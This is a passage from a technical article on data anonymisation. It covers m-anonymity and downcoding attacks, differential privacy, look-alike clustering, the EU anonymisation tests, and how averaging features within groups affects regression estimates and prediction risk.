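| Yes | No | Yes | * |
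| No | No | No | No |

Suppose the outsider knows that the data holder deleted no more than necessary. If both old people were rich, or neither was, their rows would already have matched and the holder would have left the values in place. So one must be rich and the other not. The outsider has now recovered the complete set of records, including two that are unique.

Cohen calls this downcoding. It works on methods that coarsen values along fixed levels, such as city, country and continent, and that are minimal, meaning no value could be made finer without breaking m-anonymity. He proved that for some populations and choices of levels, every such method is vulnerable. In one construction, where people fall into fairly natural clusters, an attacker can almost certainly narrow three-eighths of the attributes in a fixed share of the records, however large the table is. In a more contrived construction,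 the attacker can recover every attribute of every record with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The attacks work even if the data holder treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier. In that case, l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to m-anonymity, so they do not help.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that data holders very rarely use minimal coarsening because it is hard to compute, and that the usual heuristics coarsen more than necessary. Cohen has the better argument about computation. Finding the best coarsening is hard, but his attack only needs a table in which no single coarsening step could be undone, which is feasible to compute. The reply is stronger on actual practice, since Cohen knew of no software package that guarantees minimality and had not tested the attack on any.

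They also argue that deletion and averaging cannot be reversed. The four-person example is a counterexample for deletion, since its starred cells are deleted values. Averaging is harder to reverse. If the bank releases an average age of 34.3 for Ana, Ben and Chloe, many sets of three ages fit, and knowing the rule the bank used to form the groups would rarely narrow them down to one.

Their other proposal is to change the definition to probabilistic m-anonymity. An intruder who knows the released data, the method and any outside dataset with names must have at most a 1/m chance of linking any record correctly. Rows no longer have to match. A method that downcoding defeats therefore fails the definition, and deleting rows afterwards cannot break the guarantee. The bank could, for instance, shuffle the ages and postcodes at random among Ana, Ben and Chloe. This keeps every real value, so the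 mean and variance of each column stay the same.

Probabilistic m-anonymity is a better statement of the aim, but the data holder must show that a method achieves it. Shuffling ages and postcodes does not protect Ana from someone whose outside data include her income, so the holder still has to guess what outsiders know. Probabilistic m-anonymity also does not address attribute disclosure, which is covered by l-diversity and t-closeness.

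### The case for differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids assumptions about outsiders by adding randomness to whatever the data holder releases. Take any two datasets that differ in one person's record. For every possible set of outputs S, the probabilities must satisfy

P(output in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, second dataset).

A small ε means that the output would have been almost equally likely without Ana's record. It also limits what anyone can conclude about her membership, because seeing the output can multiply the odds that she is in the data by at most e^ε. For an outsider who starts out 50% sure, the limits are:

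| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

These limits hold even if the outsider knows every other record in the dataset, and the data holder doesn't need to decide which attributes are quasi-identifiers. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) argues that the guarantee still holds after any later processing and under any combination of releases. If the bank publishes one result with ε = 0.5 and another with ε = 0.3, the two together satisfy the definition with ε = 0.8. Chloe's exposure through two overlapping tables would have a known limit. At small ε, the noise also protects against identity and attribute disclosure, and Cohen notes that downcoding does not apply.

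Adding noise reduces accuracy, and how much depends on what the bank releases. One person barely affects the average of a large dataset, so a little noise is enough. But a released row depends entirely on one person, and hiding that person's influence takes noise as large as the differences between people. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that this makes record-level data nearly useless at the values of ε usually considered safe (1 or below). They report that many applications have used much larger values, sometimes above 50, for data still described as protected. At such values, any real protection comes from the noise itself, and the data holder has to test it by experiment.

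That is a strong argument against using differential privacy for tables of individual records, but not against using it when a bank only wants to publish statistics. A large ε doesn't prove that much has leaked, since ε limits the worst case. m-anonymity keeps rows usable and gives a bound that is easy to understand, but the bound fails when an outsider knows more than the data holder expected. A data holder can also combine the two by adding noise to group averages. As *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy* (2023) explains, one person can move a group's average by at most the attribute's range divided by the group's size.

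### Look-alike clustering

Look-alike clustering protects only the averaged features, and only from the learner. Javanmard and Mirrokni describe an attack it is meant to stop, in which the learner has a list of everyone's sensitive values without names and tries to match them to the right rows. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rows all show an income of 36, so the learner can't tell from the averages which of them earns 30.

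Other columns may help match incomes to customers. In the bank's table, income rises with age within both groups, so a learner who guessed that older customers earn more would match all six incomes correctly.

A larger m does not stop an outsider from recognising Ana's row and reading her spending. In a medical dataset, the outcome might be a diagnosis, which patients may want to protect more than any of the averaged features. Look-alike clustering is therefore suitable only when the data holder trusts the learner with the outcomes and people's identities, or protects those columns another way.

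The learner also knows who belongs to which cluster. If the bank formed the clusters from people's incomes, the averages would be closer to their real incomes, but being in the upper cluster would alone reveal that someone has a high income.

The outcomes can also leak sensitive values. Suppose spending depends on income plus noise, and the learner has estimated from the two groups that each extra thousand of income adds 10/34 ≈ 0.29 to spending. Chloe spends 2 more than her group's average. Dividing 2 by 0.29 gives 6.8 thousand, which the learner adds to her group's average income to estimate hers at 42.8 thousand. She actually earns 42 thousand. The same method gives 66.6 thousand for Farid, who earns 84 thousand. Over all six customers, the mean squared error of these estimates is 118, worse than the 64 from guessing each customer's group average.

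The method does badly here because the variation in spending within the groups is mostly noise. If the learner knows b, the effect of income on spending, its estimate of a person's income is typically off by σ/b, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The leak is therefore largest when the sensitive feature predicts the outcome well. With many sensitive features, each person's outcome gives the learner only one combined clue about all of them.

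### Recovering a value from an average

An average of m values is an equation with m unknowns. If m − 1 members of the group pool their own values, only one unknown remains:

x_m = m × average − (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_(m−1)).

Ana and Ben can together work out Chloe's income by subtracting their own incomes from the group's total: 3 × 36 − 30 − 36 = 42. They can find the size of the group by counting the rows with an income of 36, so the bank doesn't need to state it. Ana alone can calculate that the other two earn an average of (3 × 36 − 30)/2 = 39.

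Larger groups make this harder, since more people must cooperate or have public incomes. Rounding the averages also helps, especially in larger groups, because the formula multiplies the rounding error by m. With averages rounded to the nearest thousand, the last income is uncertain by 1,500 either way in a group of three and by 50,000 in a group of a hundred.

If the data holder publishes overlapping figures, an attacker can work out one person's value without anyone's cooperation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. A company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report gives a total of €480,000 for the five in one team. Anyone with both documents knows that the sixth earns €70,000. The same subtraction works on a cluster average published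 before and after someone joins. Differential privacy limits the damage in all these cases, because its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data.

### Tight and loose clusters

Even without any of these attacks, the average is itself an estimate of each member's value. If a hundred people all earn 36 thousand, their average reveals every income exactly, although m is 100. What protects an averaged value is the spread within the group, which the minimum group size does not control. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011) proposes measuring privacy in general by how wrong the attacker's estimate is, and for averages this gives a simple result. If c_j is the average of group j, n_j its size and x̄ the average of everyone, then

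Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − c_j)² + Σ n_j (c_j − x̄)².

The left side is the total variation in the data, which grouping cannot change. The first term on the right is the squared error of an attacker who guesses that each person has their group's average. The last term is the variation between groups, the only variation the learner still sees. For the bank's incomes, the equation is 2,118 = 384 + 1,734. The learner keeps 82% of the variation, and the attacker's typical error falls from 18.8 thousand with a single overall average to 8 thousand with two groups. Ben has even less protection, because his income of 36 equals his group's average.

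Any regrouping that preserves more variation for the learner reduces the attacker's squared error by the same amount. That error is also the sum of squared errors (SSE) that microaggregation tries to minimise. A low SSE is desirable when the averaged columns are quasi-identifiers, because outsiders already know those values, but when the columns are sensitive features, the grouping with the lowest SSE exposes people most. If a data holder instead formed groups of m people at random in a large dataset, the averages would keep only about 1/m of the variation, or 1% for groups of a hundred, and a model could learn little from them.

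Anonymity conflicts less with predictive accuracy than with preserving all the variation in the data. An attacker wants a person's actual income, whereas prediction requires only the income differences that affect the outcome. If those differences lie mostly between groups, wide variation within each group protects its members with little loss of accuracy.

### The tests in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Regulators used to judge anonymity by asking whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) updated these tests in its draft guidelines of July 2026. "No Record Isolation" requires that no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. "No Linkage", as the law firm William Fry summarises it, requires that nobody can link a record,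 with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. "No Inference" rules out conclusions about an identifiable person that could affect them and that depend on the data about them rather than on general knowledge. Both of the bank's tables fail the isolation test because it covers every column, and exact spending makes each row unique. m-anonymity on the quasi-identifiers alone is therefore not enough to pass.

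Failing a test does not automatically make the data personal, but the data holder must then examine whether anyone could realistically identify people. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone, because some recipients may have no means of identifying anyone. The EDPB adds that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. Its draft was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). In the same month, the member states agreed to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data in their position on a planned reform, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate the reform with the European Parliament.

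## How group averages change a fitted regression

A linear regression estimates how much the outcome changes with each feature. If the data contain many records and few features, averaging a feature within groups can leave this estimate almost unchanged, depending on how the data holder formed the groups and which other features the model uses.

### Average plus deviation

We can write each person's value as x = c + z, where c is their group's average and z is their deviation from it. The deviations in each group add up to zero, so z is uncorrelated with c across the whole dataset. *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (2021) expresses the same idea by treating microaggregation as a conditional expectation. If we know only which group someone belongs to, the group average is the best guess of their value in terms of squared error.

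Suppose the true relationship is y = a + bx + ε, where ε is noise. Substituting for x gives

y = a + bc + (bz + ε).

Someone who has only the averages can fit a line to y and c by least squares. The slope of that line is

b̂ = b + cov(c, ε) / var(c).

The term bz drops out because z is uncorrelated with c. The estimated slope is correct on average if the group averages are also unrelated to the noise, as they are when the data holder groups people by x itself.

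Suppose six people have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 and 80 thousand, and an outcome that is exactly twice their income. If the three lowest earners form one group and the three highest form another, the groups have average incomes of 30 and 70 and average outcomes of 60 and 140. The line fitted to these averages has a slope of (140 − 60)/(70 − 30) = 2, the same as in the raw data.

Predictions for individuals are less accurate when they also use the averages. For the person who earns 20, the model predicts 2 × 30 = 60, but the true outcome is 40. The error is the slope times the person's deviation from the group average, 2 × (−10) = −20. Over all six people, the mean squared error is b² var(z) = 267. The same model makes no errors when it uses their real incomes.

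### Berkson error and ordinary measurement error

Statisticians call this kind of inaccuracy Berkson error, after a 1950 paper by Berkson. The National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, gives the example of occupational health studies, which often assign every worker in a subgroup the subgroup's average exposure. According to *Berkson Error* (2026), values predicted by a regression model also have Berkson error, because the true value is the prediction plus a residual that is independent of the prediction.

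In ordinary or "classical" measurement error, the recorded value is the true value plus independent noise e. Recorded values then vary more than the true ones, whereas group averages vary less. Classical error also shrinks the slope, by a factor of

var(x) / (var(x) + var(e)).

In the example, the incomes have a variance of 467 and the deviations a variance of 67. If the data holder had added random noise with a variance of 67 instead of averaging, the estimated slope in a large dataset with the same spread of incomes would be 2 × 467/(467 + 67) = 1.75. Averaging changes the incomes by the same typical amount without biasing the slope.

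Averaging makes the slope less precise. If σ² is the variance of ε, the sampling variance of the slope rises from σ²/Σ(x − x̄)² to σ²/Σ(c − x̄)². The averages in the example keep 2,400 of the 2,800 units of variation, or 86%, so a thousand averaged incomes estimate the slope about as precisely as 857 exact ones. The National Cancer Institute gives a similar rule for measurement error in general: the effective sample size is the actual size multiplied by the squared correlation between recorded and true values.

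Averaging the training data makes predictions only slightly less accurate. With a thousand people and income as the only feature, estimation error raises the prediction risk about 0.20% above the noise variance when the training incomes are exact and 0.22% when they are averaged, provided that predictions for new people use their real incomes. Averaging cannot improve on the raw fit here, because ordinary least squares is already the most precise unbiased linear method. It can improve predictions only under other conditions, such as when there are many features relative to the number of records.

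Even with well-formed groups, the slope can be biased if the relationship is curved, as it is in most models of yes-or-no outcomes. According to *Biases in estimating the effect of cumulative exposure in log-linear models* (2000), assigning average exposures can cause substantial bias in such models. Suppose the risk of a disease doubles with every 10 units of exposure. Workers with exposures of 20, 30 and 40 have risks of 4, 8 and 16 in 10,000, and those with 60, 70 and 80 have risks of 64, 128 and 256. The average risk rises 16-fold between average exposures of 30 and 70, which is still a doubling for every 10 units. But if the second group's exposures are 50, 70 and 90, its average risk is 224 in 10,000, which is 24 times the first group's. A model fitted to these averages would give a 2.2-fold increase in risk for every 10 units. This bias arises because exposures vary more in the second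 group than in the first. For logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, the National Cancer Institute considers the linear results a good approximation when the effect is modest and the outcome is rare.

### Other features can pick up the lost deviation

In look-alike clustering, the model uses averaged features alongside exact ones. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) state in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* that this also requires the deviation lost in averaging to be uncorrelated with the other features in the model.

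Suppose the six people are aged 30, 35, 40, 40, 45 and 50, and the bank leaves their ages exact. The outcome is still twice their income, so age has no effect of its own, and a regression on the raw data gives it a coefficient of zero. Within each group, however, the older people earn more. With incomes averaged, least squares gives

outcome = 1 × average income + 4 × age − 110.

With group averages, income's coefficient is half as large, and age appears to matter a great deal. Age is now the only column that differs between people in the same group, so it stands in for the missing income differences in the regression.

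In general, let b and g be the true coefficients of the averaged feature and the exact one. Let q be the amount by which the deviation z rises per unit of the exact feature, after allowing for c, and let u be the amount by which the exact feature rises per unit of c. In a large dataset, the estimates approach

b − bqu for the averaged feature, and g + bq for the exact one.

In the example, b = 2, g = 0, q = 2 and u = 0.25, so the coefficients are 1 and 4. If q is zero, both estimates are correct.

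The biased coefficients can still predict well. The model fits all six people perfectly when it receives average incomes, but its predictions are wrong by 10 for four of them when it receives real incomes. The model without age predicts perfectly from real incomes and poorly from averages. Whether new cases contain real or average incomes therefore affects which features a model should use.

Boe and colleagues describe a remedy called regression calibration, which replaces the imprecise value with an estimate based on that value and every other feature in the outcome model. In their simulation, the result was approximately unbiased only when the estimate and the outcome model used the same features. They also used data from a study of 16,415 Hispanic and Latino people in the United States to estimate potassium intake from self-reports and personal characteristics, including supplement use.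 When the outcome model also included supplement use, a 20% higher intake was associated with 24% lower odds of high blood pressure. When it did not, the odds were only 10% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This remedy can undo the protection that anonymising the data provides. In the six-person example, the best estimate of someone's income from their group and age is their exact income.

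### Grouping by the outcome

*An Investigation of the Consequences of Partial Aggregation of Micro-Economic Data* (Feige and Watts, 1972) is an early study of these effects, based on the accounts of nearly 5,400 American banks. Feige and Watts compared twenty regression models under three levels of averaging and seven rules for ordering the records. They showed that grouping by a feature leaves the estimates unbiased, and suggested that grouping by the outcome might bias them.

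A small example shows what goes wrong. Here the outcome is income plus noise, and the raw data give a slope of exactly 1:

| Income | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 16 | 8 | 36 | 34 | 62 | 54 |

Grouping the three lowest and three highest incomes gives average incomes of 20 and 50 and the same average outcomes, so the slope is still 1. If the data holder sorts by outcome instead, the people who earn 30 and 40 swap groups. The average incomes are now 23.3 and 46.7, the average outcomes are 19.3 and 50.7, and the slope is 1.34. Sorting by outcome has put people with unusually high outcomes for their income in the upper group and people with unusually low ones in the lower group, so the covariance between the averages and the noise, cov(c, ε), is no longer zero.

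Schmid and Schneeweiss (2005), in *Estimation of a Linear Regression under Microaggregation with the Response Variable*, worked out the size of this bias for large datasets. With groups of m people, least squares multiplies every slope by

m / (1 + (m − 1)R²),

where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain in the raw data. Sorting by outcome preserves nearly all the variation in the outcome. It also preserves the part of each feature that moves with the outcome, but averaging cuts the variance of the rest to 1/m. For m = 3 and R² = 0.5, the slope comes out 1.5 times too large. As m grows, the factor approaches 1/R², so the bias is worst when the outcome is hard to predict.

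Data holders can cause this bias by accident, because they often anonymise a table without knowing which column someone will later want to predict. Schmid extended the analysis to any sorting variable in *The Effect of Single-Axis Sorting on the Estimation of a Linear Regression* (2009). The bias disappears if that variable is uncorrelated with the noise or with all the features. Sorting by a weighted sum of the features therefore causes no bias, but including the outcome in the sum generally does.

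### The Munich simulations

Schmid and Schneeweiss, then at the University of Munich, also compared five grouping methods by simulation in *The Effect of Microaggregation Procedures on the Estimation of Linear Models* (2005). They drew one normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1, multiplied it by a chosen slope and added normal noise to get the outcome. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, with 50 to 400 records. The average estimates for a true slope of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 were:

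| Grouping method | 50 records, groups of 3 | 400 records, groups of 3 | 200 records, groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by the outcome | 1.545 | 1.508 | 1.866 |
| Sorting by the first principal component | 1.330 | 1.310 | 1.461 |
| Ward clustering, with a minimum group size | 1.084 | 1.014 | 1.137 |
| Grouping the nearest records | 1.044 | 1.009 | 1.015 |
| Ranking each column separately | 0.985 | 1.002 | 0.981 |

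The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most. Here it includes the outcome, which is why using it biases the estimate. Ward clustering merges similar records, and the nearest-records method is a forerunner of MDAV. Both also use the outcome, but their bias shrinks as the data become denser and the members of each group become more alike. It shrinks more slowly with more features. When Schmid and Schneeweiss added a second feature, the nearest-records estimate with 400 records rose from 1.009 to 1.030.

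The error also depends on the strength of the relationship. With a true slope of 5 and the same noise, sorting by the outcome gave an estimated slope of 5.13 at 400 records, an error of less than 3%. No method showed a systematic bias when the true slope was zero.

Unlike look-alike clustering, these simulations averaged the outcome as well as the feature. Averaging the outcome does not affect the slope when all the model's features are averaged within the same groups. Everyone in a group then has the same feature values, so least squares uses only the group's total outcome, which averaging does not change. The bias from sorting by the outcome therefore also affects look-alike data in which every feature is averaged. If some features stay exact, or if the data holder groups each column separately, averaging the outcome can change the coefficients.

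Averaging the outcome makes the fitted slope look more precise than it is. With groups of m, the n rows of the released table contain only n/m different records. *Statistical Inference in a Simple Linear Model Under Microaggregation* (Schmid, Schneeweiss and Küchenhoff, 2005) showed that a significance test on all n rows too often finds effects that do not exist. With groups of three, standard software would understate the uncertainty of the slope by a factor of about √3, or 1.7. Using each distinct record once solves the problem, and in large samples the test is then as powerful as one on the raw data.

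Schmid and colleagues also proved that grouping by the feature does not reduce precision in large samples. In their simulation with groups of three, 1,200 records and a slope of 1, the 95% confidence interval had an average width of 0.169, compared with 0.170 for the raw data. With 50 records, however, the 95% intervals contained the true slope only 90–94% of the time.

The large-sample result keeps the group size fixed while the number of records grows, so neighbours in the sorted list become almost identical. The differences between the original values and their group averages then vanish, which restores precision but removes the privacy protection those differences gave. If each group still covers a broad range of values, the slope remains unbiased but the loss of precision persists.

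### Correcting the bias

The bias from sorting by the outcome can be removed if the analyst knows the group size and the sorting variable. Schmid and Schneeweiss's correction divides the estimated slopes by

m − (m − 1)R̃²,

where R̃² is the share of variance explained in the averaged data. This share is misleadingly high. In the simulated case with R² = 0.5 and groups of three, it approaches 0.75, so the analyst divides by 3 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, which is exactly the bias. The corrected estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true slope as the dataset grows.

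The estimate from group averages is also less precise than the raw estimate. In the simulation by Schmid and colleagues with 1,200 records and a slope of 1, the interval widened from 0.170 to 0.231. An analyst would need about 1.8 times as many records to recover the lost precision.

The Munich researchers then tried their methods on real data from about 2,050 households in the city, using floor space and year of construction to explain monthly rent. In groups of three, the estimated effects of floor space were:

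| Data | Euros per extra square metre | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.28 | 0.150 |
| Sorted by rent, uncorrected | 10.20 | 0.130 |
| Sorted by rent, corrected | 6.82 | 0.212 |
| Each column ranked separately | 7.30 | 0.149 |

Sorting by rent inflated the estimate by 40% but lowered the reported standard error, so the inflated estimate looked more reliable than the correct one. After the correction, the estimate was 6% too low. The theory behind the correction assumes normally distributed data. Schmid found that skewed or heavy-tailed data can bias the corrected estimate, although moderate departures from normality have little effect.

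### Ranking each column separately

The method with the smallest error on the rent data sorts and averages each column separately. Schmid (2005) proved in *Estimation of a Linear Model under Microaggregation by Individual Ranking* that the resulting estimates are consistent and, for normally distributed data, as precise in large samples as those from the raw data. The estimates need no correction, even though the method also averages the outcome.

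The weakness is anonymity. Schmid illustrates the procedure with six records and groups of three:

| Original x | Original y | Released x | Released y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 |

Each released value occurs three times in its column, but the combinations (2, 4) and (6, 8) each occur only once, so the table is only 1-anonymous if both columns are quasi-identifiers. Schmid acknowledges that the disclosure risk is relatively high. Grouping whole records by their features instead gives m-anonymity on the averaged columns, and it leaves the slopes unbiased if the model uses no other features.

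## The exact prediction error of training on cluster averages

Averaging could not improve on the raw data in the regressions above, which had many records for each coefficient. It may improve on the raw data when a bank holds hundreds of facts about each customer but knows the outcomes of only a few hundred customers. For this case, Javanmard and Mirrokni derived formulas for the prediction risk of a model trained on cluster averages and of one trained on the raw data. The formulas are exact in the limit of very large datasets that follow an idealised model.

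### An idealised population

Each person has d features, of which p are sensitive. The outcome is a weighted sum of all the features plus noise:

y = x_s · θ_s + x_ns · θ_ns + ε.

Here x_s and x_ns are the person's sensitive and non-sensitive features, θ_s and θ_ns are the true coefficients, and ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

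Everyone belongs to one of K clusters. A person's features x are the centre μ_j of their cluster plus a personal deviation z, so x = μ_j + z. The deviations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. This model is a Gaussian mixture.

Independence is a strong assumption because real features are usually correlated, and the formulas do not cover that case. Assuming independence rules out the earlier problem of an exact feature, such as age, picking up the income differences that averaging removed.

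The squared length of the sensitive coefficients, r_s², is the sum of their squares. It equals the variance that personal deviations in the sensitive features add to the outcome within a cluster. The alignment ρ is the share of r_s² that lies in the directions spanned by the cluster centres. Suppose the sensitive features are income and savings, with true coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, so that r_s² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If there are two clusters, one centred on an income of 5 and the other on −5, and both have average savings of zero, the centres span only the income direction, so ρ is 0.36.

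### Minimum-norm least squares

The learner fits the coefficients by least squares. With more features than training cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the training outcomes exactly, and Javanmard and Mirrokni choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent, a standard way of training models, also reaches this solution if all coefficients start at zero. With fewer features than cases, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares.

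Javanmard and Mirrokni compare a model trained on the raw features with one trained after replacing each person's sensitive features with their cluster's average. Both models make predictions for new people using those people's raw features.

The analysis lets the numbers of cases and features grow together, so that d/n approaches a constant ψ_d and p/n approaches a constant ψ_p, while K stays fixed. In this limit, chance variation averages out and the risk converges to a fixed number. If only n grew, every coefficient would eventually become exact, and the analysis would leave out the errors that come from having too few cases per feature.

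### The limits with enough training cases

For the raw data, with ψ_d below 1, the risk approaches

σ² / (1 − ψ_d).

For cluster averages, with ψ_d − ψ_p below 1, it approaches

(σ² + r_s²) / (1 − (ψ_d − ψ_p)) − ρr_s².

The difference ψ_d − ψ_p is the number of non-sensitive features per training case. (Some copies of the paper drop the minus sign, which makes it look like a product.)

The risk when training on the raw data is σ² × n/(n − d). Each coefficient uses up one case's worth of information, so as the number of features d approaches the number of cases n, less information remains to average out the noise and the risk rises. The risk does not depend on the size of the true coefficients, because least squares is unbiased when there are more cases than features.

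Suppose the bank has 1,000 customers and 500 features, 200 of them sensitive, with σ = 1, r_s = 1 and ρ = 0.3. The raw fit then has a risk of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. For cluster averages, the risk is 2/(1 − 0.3) − 0.3 = 2.56. The second formula is easier to understand when written as a sum:

σ² + (1 − ρ)r_s² + (σ² + r_s²) × (ψ_d − ψ_p) / (1 − (ψ_d − ψ_p)).

- σ², here 1, is the noise in the new person's outcome.
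- (1 − ρ)r_s², here 0.7, comes from sensitive coefficients that the averages cannot reveal. In the example with income and savings, both clusters have the same average savings, so the learner has no data on the effect of savings and the minimum-norm rule sets it to zero.
- The remaining 0.86 is estimation error in the non-sensitive coefficients. The learner cannot see the personal deviations in the sensitive features, so their effect on the outcome acts as additional noise and raises the variance from σ² to σ² + r_s².

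In the limit, the learner estimates the coefficients along the directions of the centres exactly, so they add no error to the sum. It can do this because there are at most K such directions, and the number of people providing information about each keeps growing.

The term −ρr_s² appears only because predictions for new people use their raw features. The learner estimates the effect of income from differences between clusters, then applies it to a new person's exact income. If the new person's sensitive features were also replaced by cluster averages, their deviation from those averages would remain unexplained, and the risk would be (σ² + r_s²)/(1 − (ψ_d − ψ_p)), or 2.86 in the bank example.

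This benefit may be small in practice. If the sensitive coefficients point in a random direction, ρ is K/p on average, or 0.015 with three clusters and 200 sensitive features. An alignment of 0.3 requires the clusters to differ much more than they would by chance on the features that matter for the outcome.

When ψ_d − ψ_p is below 1, many other quantities have no effect on the risk, including the size of the non-sensitive coefficients, the relative sizes of the clusters, differences between clusters in their non-sensitive features, and the distance between the centres. Distance has no effect because the number of people in each cluster grows without limit, so the coefficients along the centres' directions can eventually be estimated even when the centres lie close together.

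### Deleting the sensitive features

If every centre is zero, the averaged columns contain only zeros and ρ is zero. The formula for cluster averages becomes

(σ² + r_s²) / (1 − (ψ_d − ψ_p)),

and training on averages amounts to deleting the sensitive features. Javanmard and Mirrokni note that this agrees with an earlier result by Hastie and colleagues for regressions that omit relevant features. (Hastie and colleagues leave the new person's noise out of their definition of risk, so their figure is lower by σ².)

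That earlier result holds for independent features with a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no extreme tails, even if they are not normally distributed. At least in this special case, then, the formula depends on the features being independent, and assuming a normal distribution only simplifies the proof.

### The peak moves

Both formulas grow without limit as their denominators approach zero. This happens at ψ_d = 1 for the raw data, where there are as many features as training cases, and at ψ_d − ψ_p = 1 for cluster averages, where there are as many non-sensitive features as training cases. The sensitive features have little effect on the second point because three clusters have only three different sets of averages, however many columns the table contains.

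The table gives the limiting risks for 500 features, 200 of them sensitive, and three clusters of equal size. The cluster centres are orthogonal vectors of length 5. The other parameters are σ = 1, r_s = 1, ρ = 0.3 and r_ns = 2, where r_ns is the length of the vector of non-sensitive coefficients.

| Training cases | ψ_d | Risk, raw data | ψ_d − ψ_p | Risk, cluster averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
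| 2,000 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| 600 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 1.00 | unbounded | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 1.25 | 5.9 | 0.75 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 1.67 | 4.4 | 1.00 | unbounded |
| 200 | 2.50 | 4.6 | 1.50 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 5.3 | 3.00 | 5.5 |

A model that predicted zero for everyone would have a risk of 8.5, so both fits are worse than useless near their peaks.

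At the peak, only one set of coefficients reproduces the training outcomes, including their noise, and those coefficients are usually very large. Hastie and colleagues explain that the risk falls again when there are more features than cases because the additional columns let the fit spread the same adjustment over more coefficients, so each can be smaller. This second fall is known as double descent. Collecting more data can therefore increase the risk. For a model trained on raw data, going from 300 to 400 customers raises the risk from 4.4 to 5.9. For cluster averages, a similar increase occurs between 100 and 200 customers.

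### The limits with too few training cases

Besides the peaks, Javanmard and Mirrokni needed to assume that the clusters have the same centre on all non-sensitive features, and that their centres on the sensitive features have equal length and are at right angles to each other. They believe a similar but longer derivation would cover the general case.

The assumption that the clusters don't differ on any non-sensitive feature in the model is hard to reconcile with the idea of forming the clusters from those features to protect privacy. If the assumption holds, nobody can use those features to work out which cluster a person belongs to, so the holder would have to form the clusters from some other dataset.

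The formulas are simplest when all clusters are equally large. Let φ stand for ψ_d − ψ_p, let μ be the length of each centre, and let v = μ²/K. When φ is above 1, the risk of training on cluster averages approaches

(σ² + r_s²) × φ/(φ − 1) + (1 − 1/φ)r_ns² − ρr_s² + a²(1 + vφ/(φ − 1)),

where a = √ρ r_s / (1 + v/(φ − 1)).

With 100 training cases, these four terms are 3.0, 2.7, −0.3 and 0.15:

- The 3.0 is noise, including the hidden deviations. It is largest just beyond the peak and shrinks as φ grows.
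- The 2.7 reflects what the training cases cannot reveal about the non-sensitive features. A hundred cases span at most 100 of the 300 possible directions, so the fit misses two-thirds of r_ns², which is 4.
- The −0.3 is the same benefit from raw new cases as before.
- The 0.15 is the cost of learning the coefficients along the centres imperfectly. The minimum-norm rule makes all coefficients smaller, including these, and a is the length of the error that remains.

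The last error term shrinks towards zero as the norms of the cluster centres grow, because even small coefficients then produce large differences between clusters. The distance between clusters therefore affects the risk here, although it did not when there were enough training cases.

For the raw data, when ψ_d is above 1, the corresponding limit is

(σ² + (1 + v)b²) × ψ_d/(ψ_d − 1) + (1 − 1/ψ_d)((1 − ρ)r_s² + r_ns²),

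where b = √ρ r_s / (1 + (1 + v)/(ψ_d − 1)).

The structure is similar, with b as the remaining error along the centres. The hidden deviations no longer count as noise, because the learner has access to them. But the fit now misses part of the sensitive coefficients as well as part of the non-sensitive ones, since both must be estimated from the same limited number of cases. Training on the averages therefore gives the lower risk under some conditions.

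### The idea behind the proof

The personal deviations form a table of random numbers with one row per person and one column per feature, and every entry affects the fitted coefficients. Javanmard and Mirrokni analyze this table with the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi gave the theorem its present form in 2015, building on an inequality that Gordon published in 1988.

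The first step is to rewrite the squared error. For any number e,

e²/2 = the maximum over v of (ve − v²/2),

since the expression is largest at v = e. Applying this to every training case turns least squares into a search for coefficients that minimise a maximum. If G is the random table, u the error in the coefficients and v now the list of all the values from the maximisation, the problem has the form

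minimise over u, maximise over v: uᵀGv + f(u, v).

The theorem allows a mathematician to study a simpler problem instead:

minimise over u, maximise over v: ‖u‖ g · v + ‖v‖ h · u + f(u, v).

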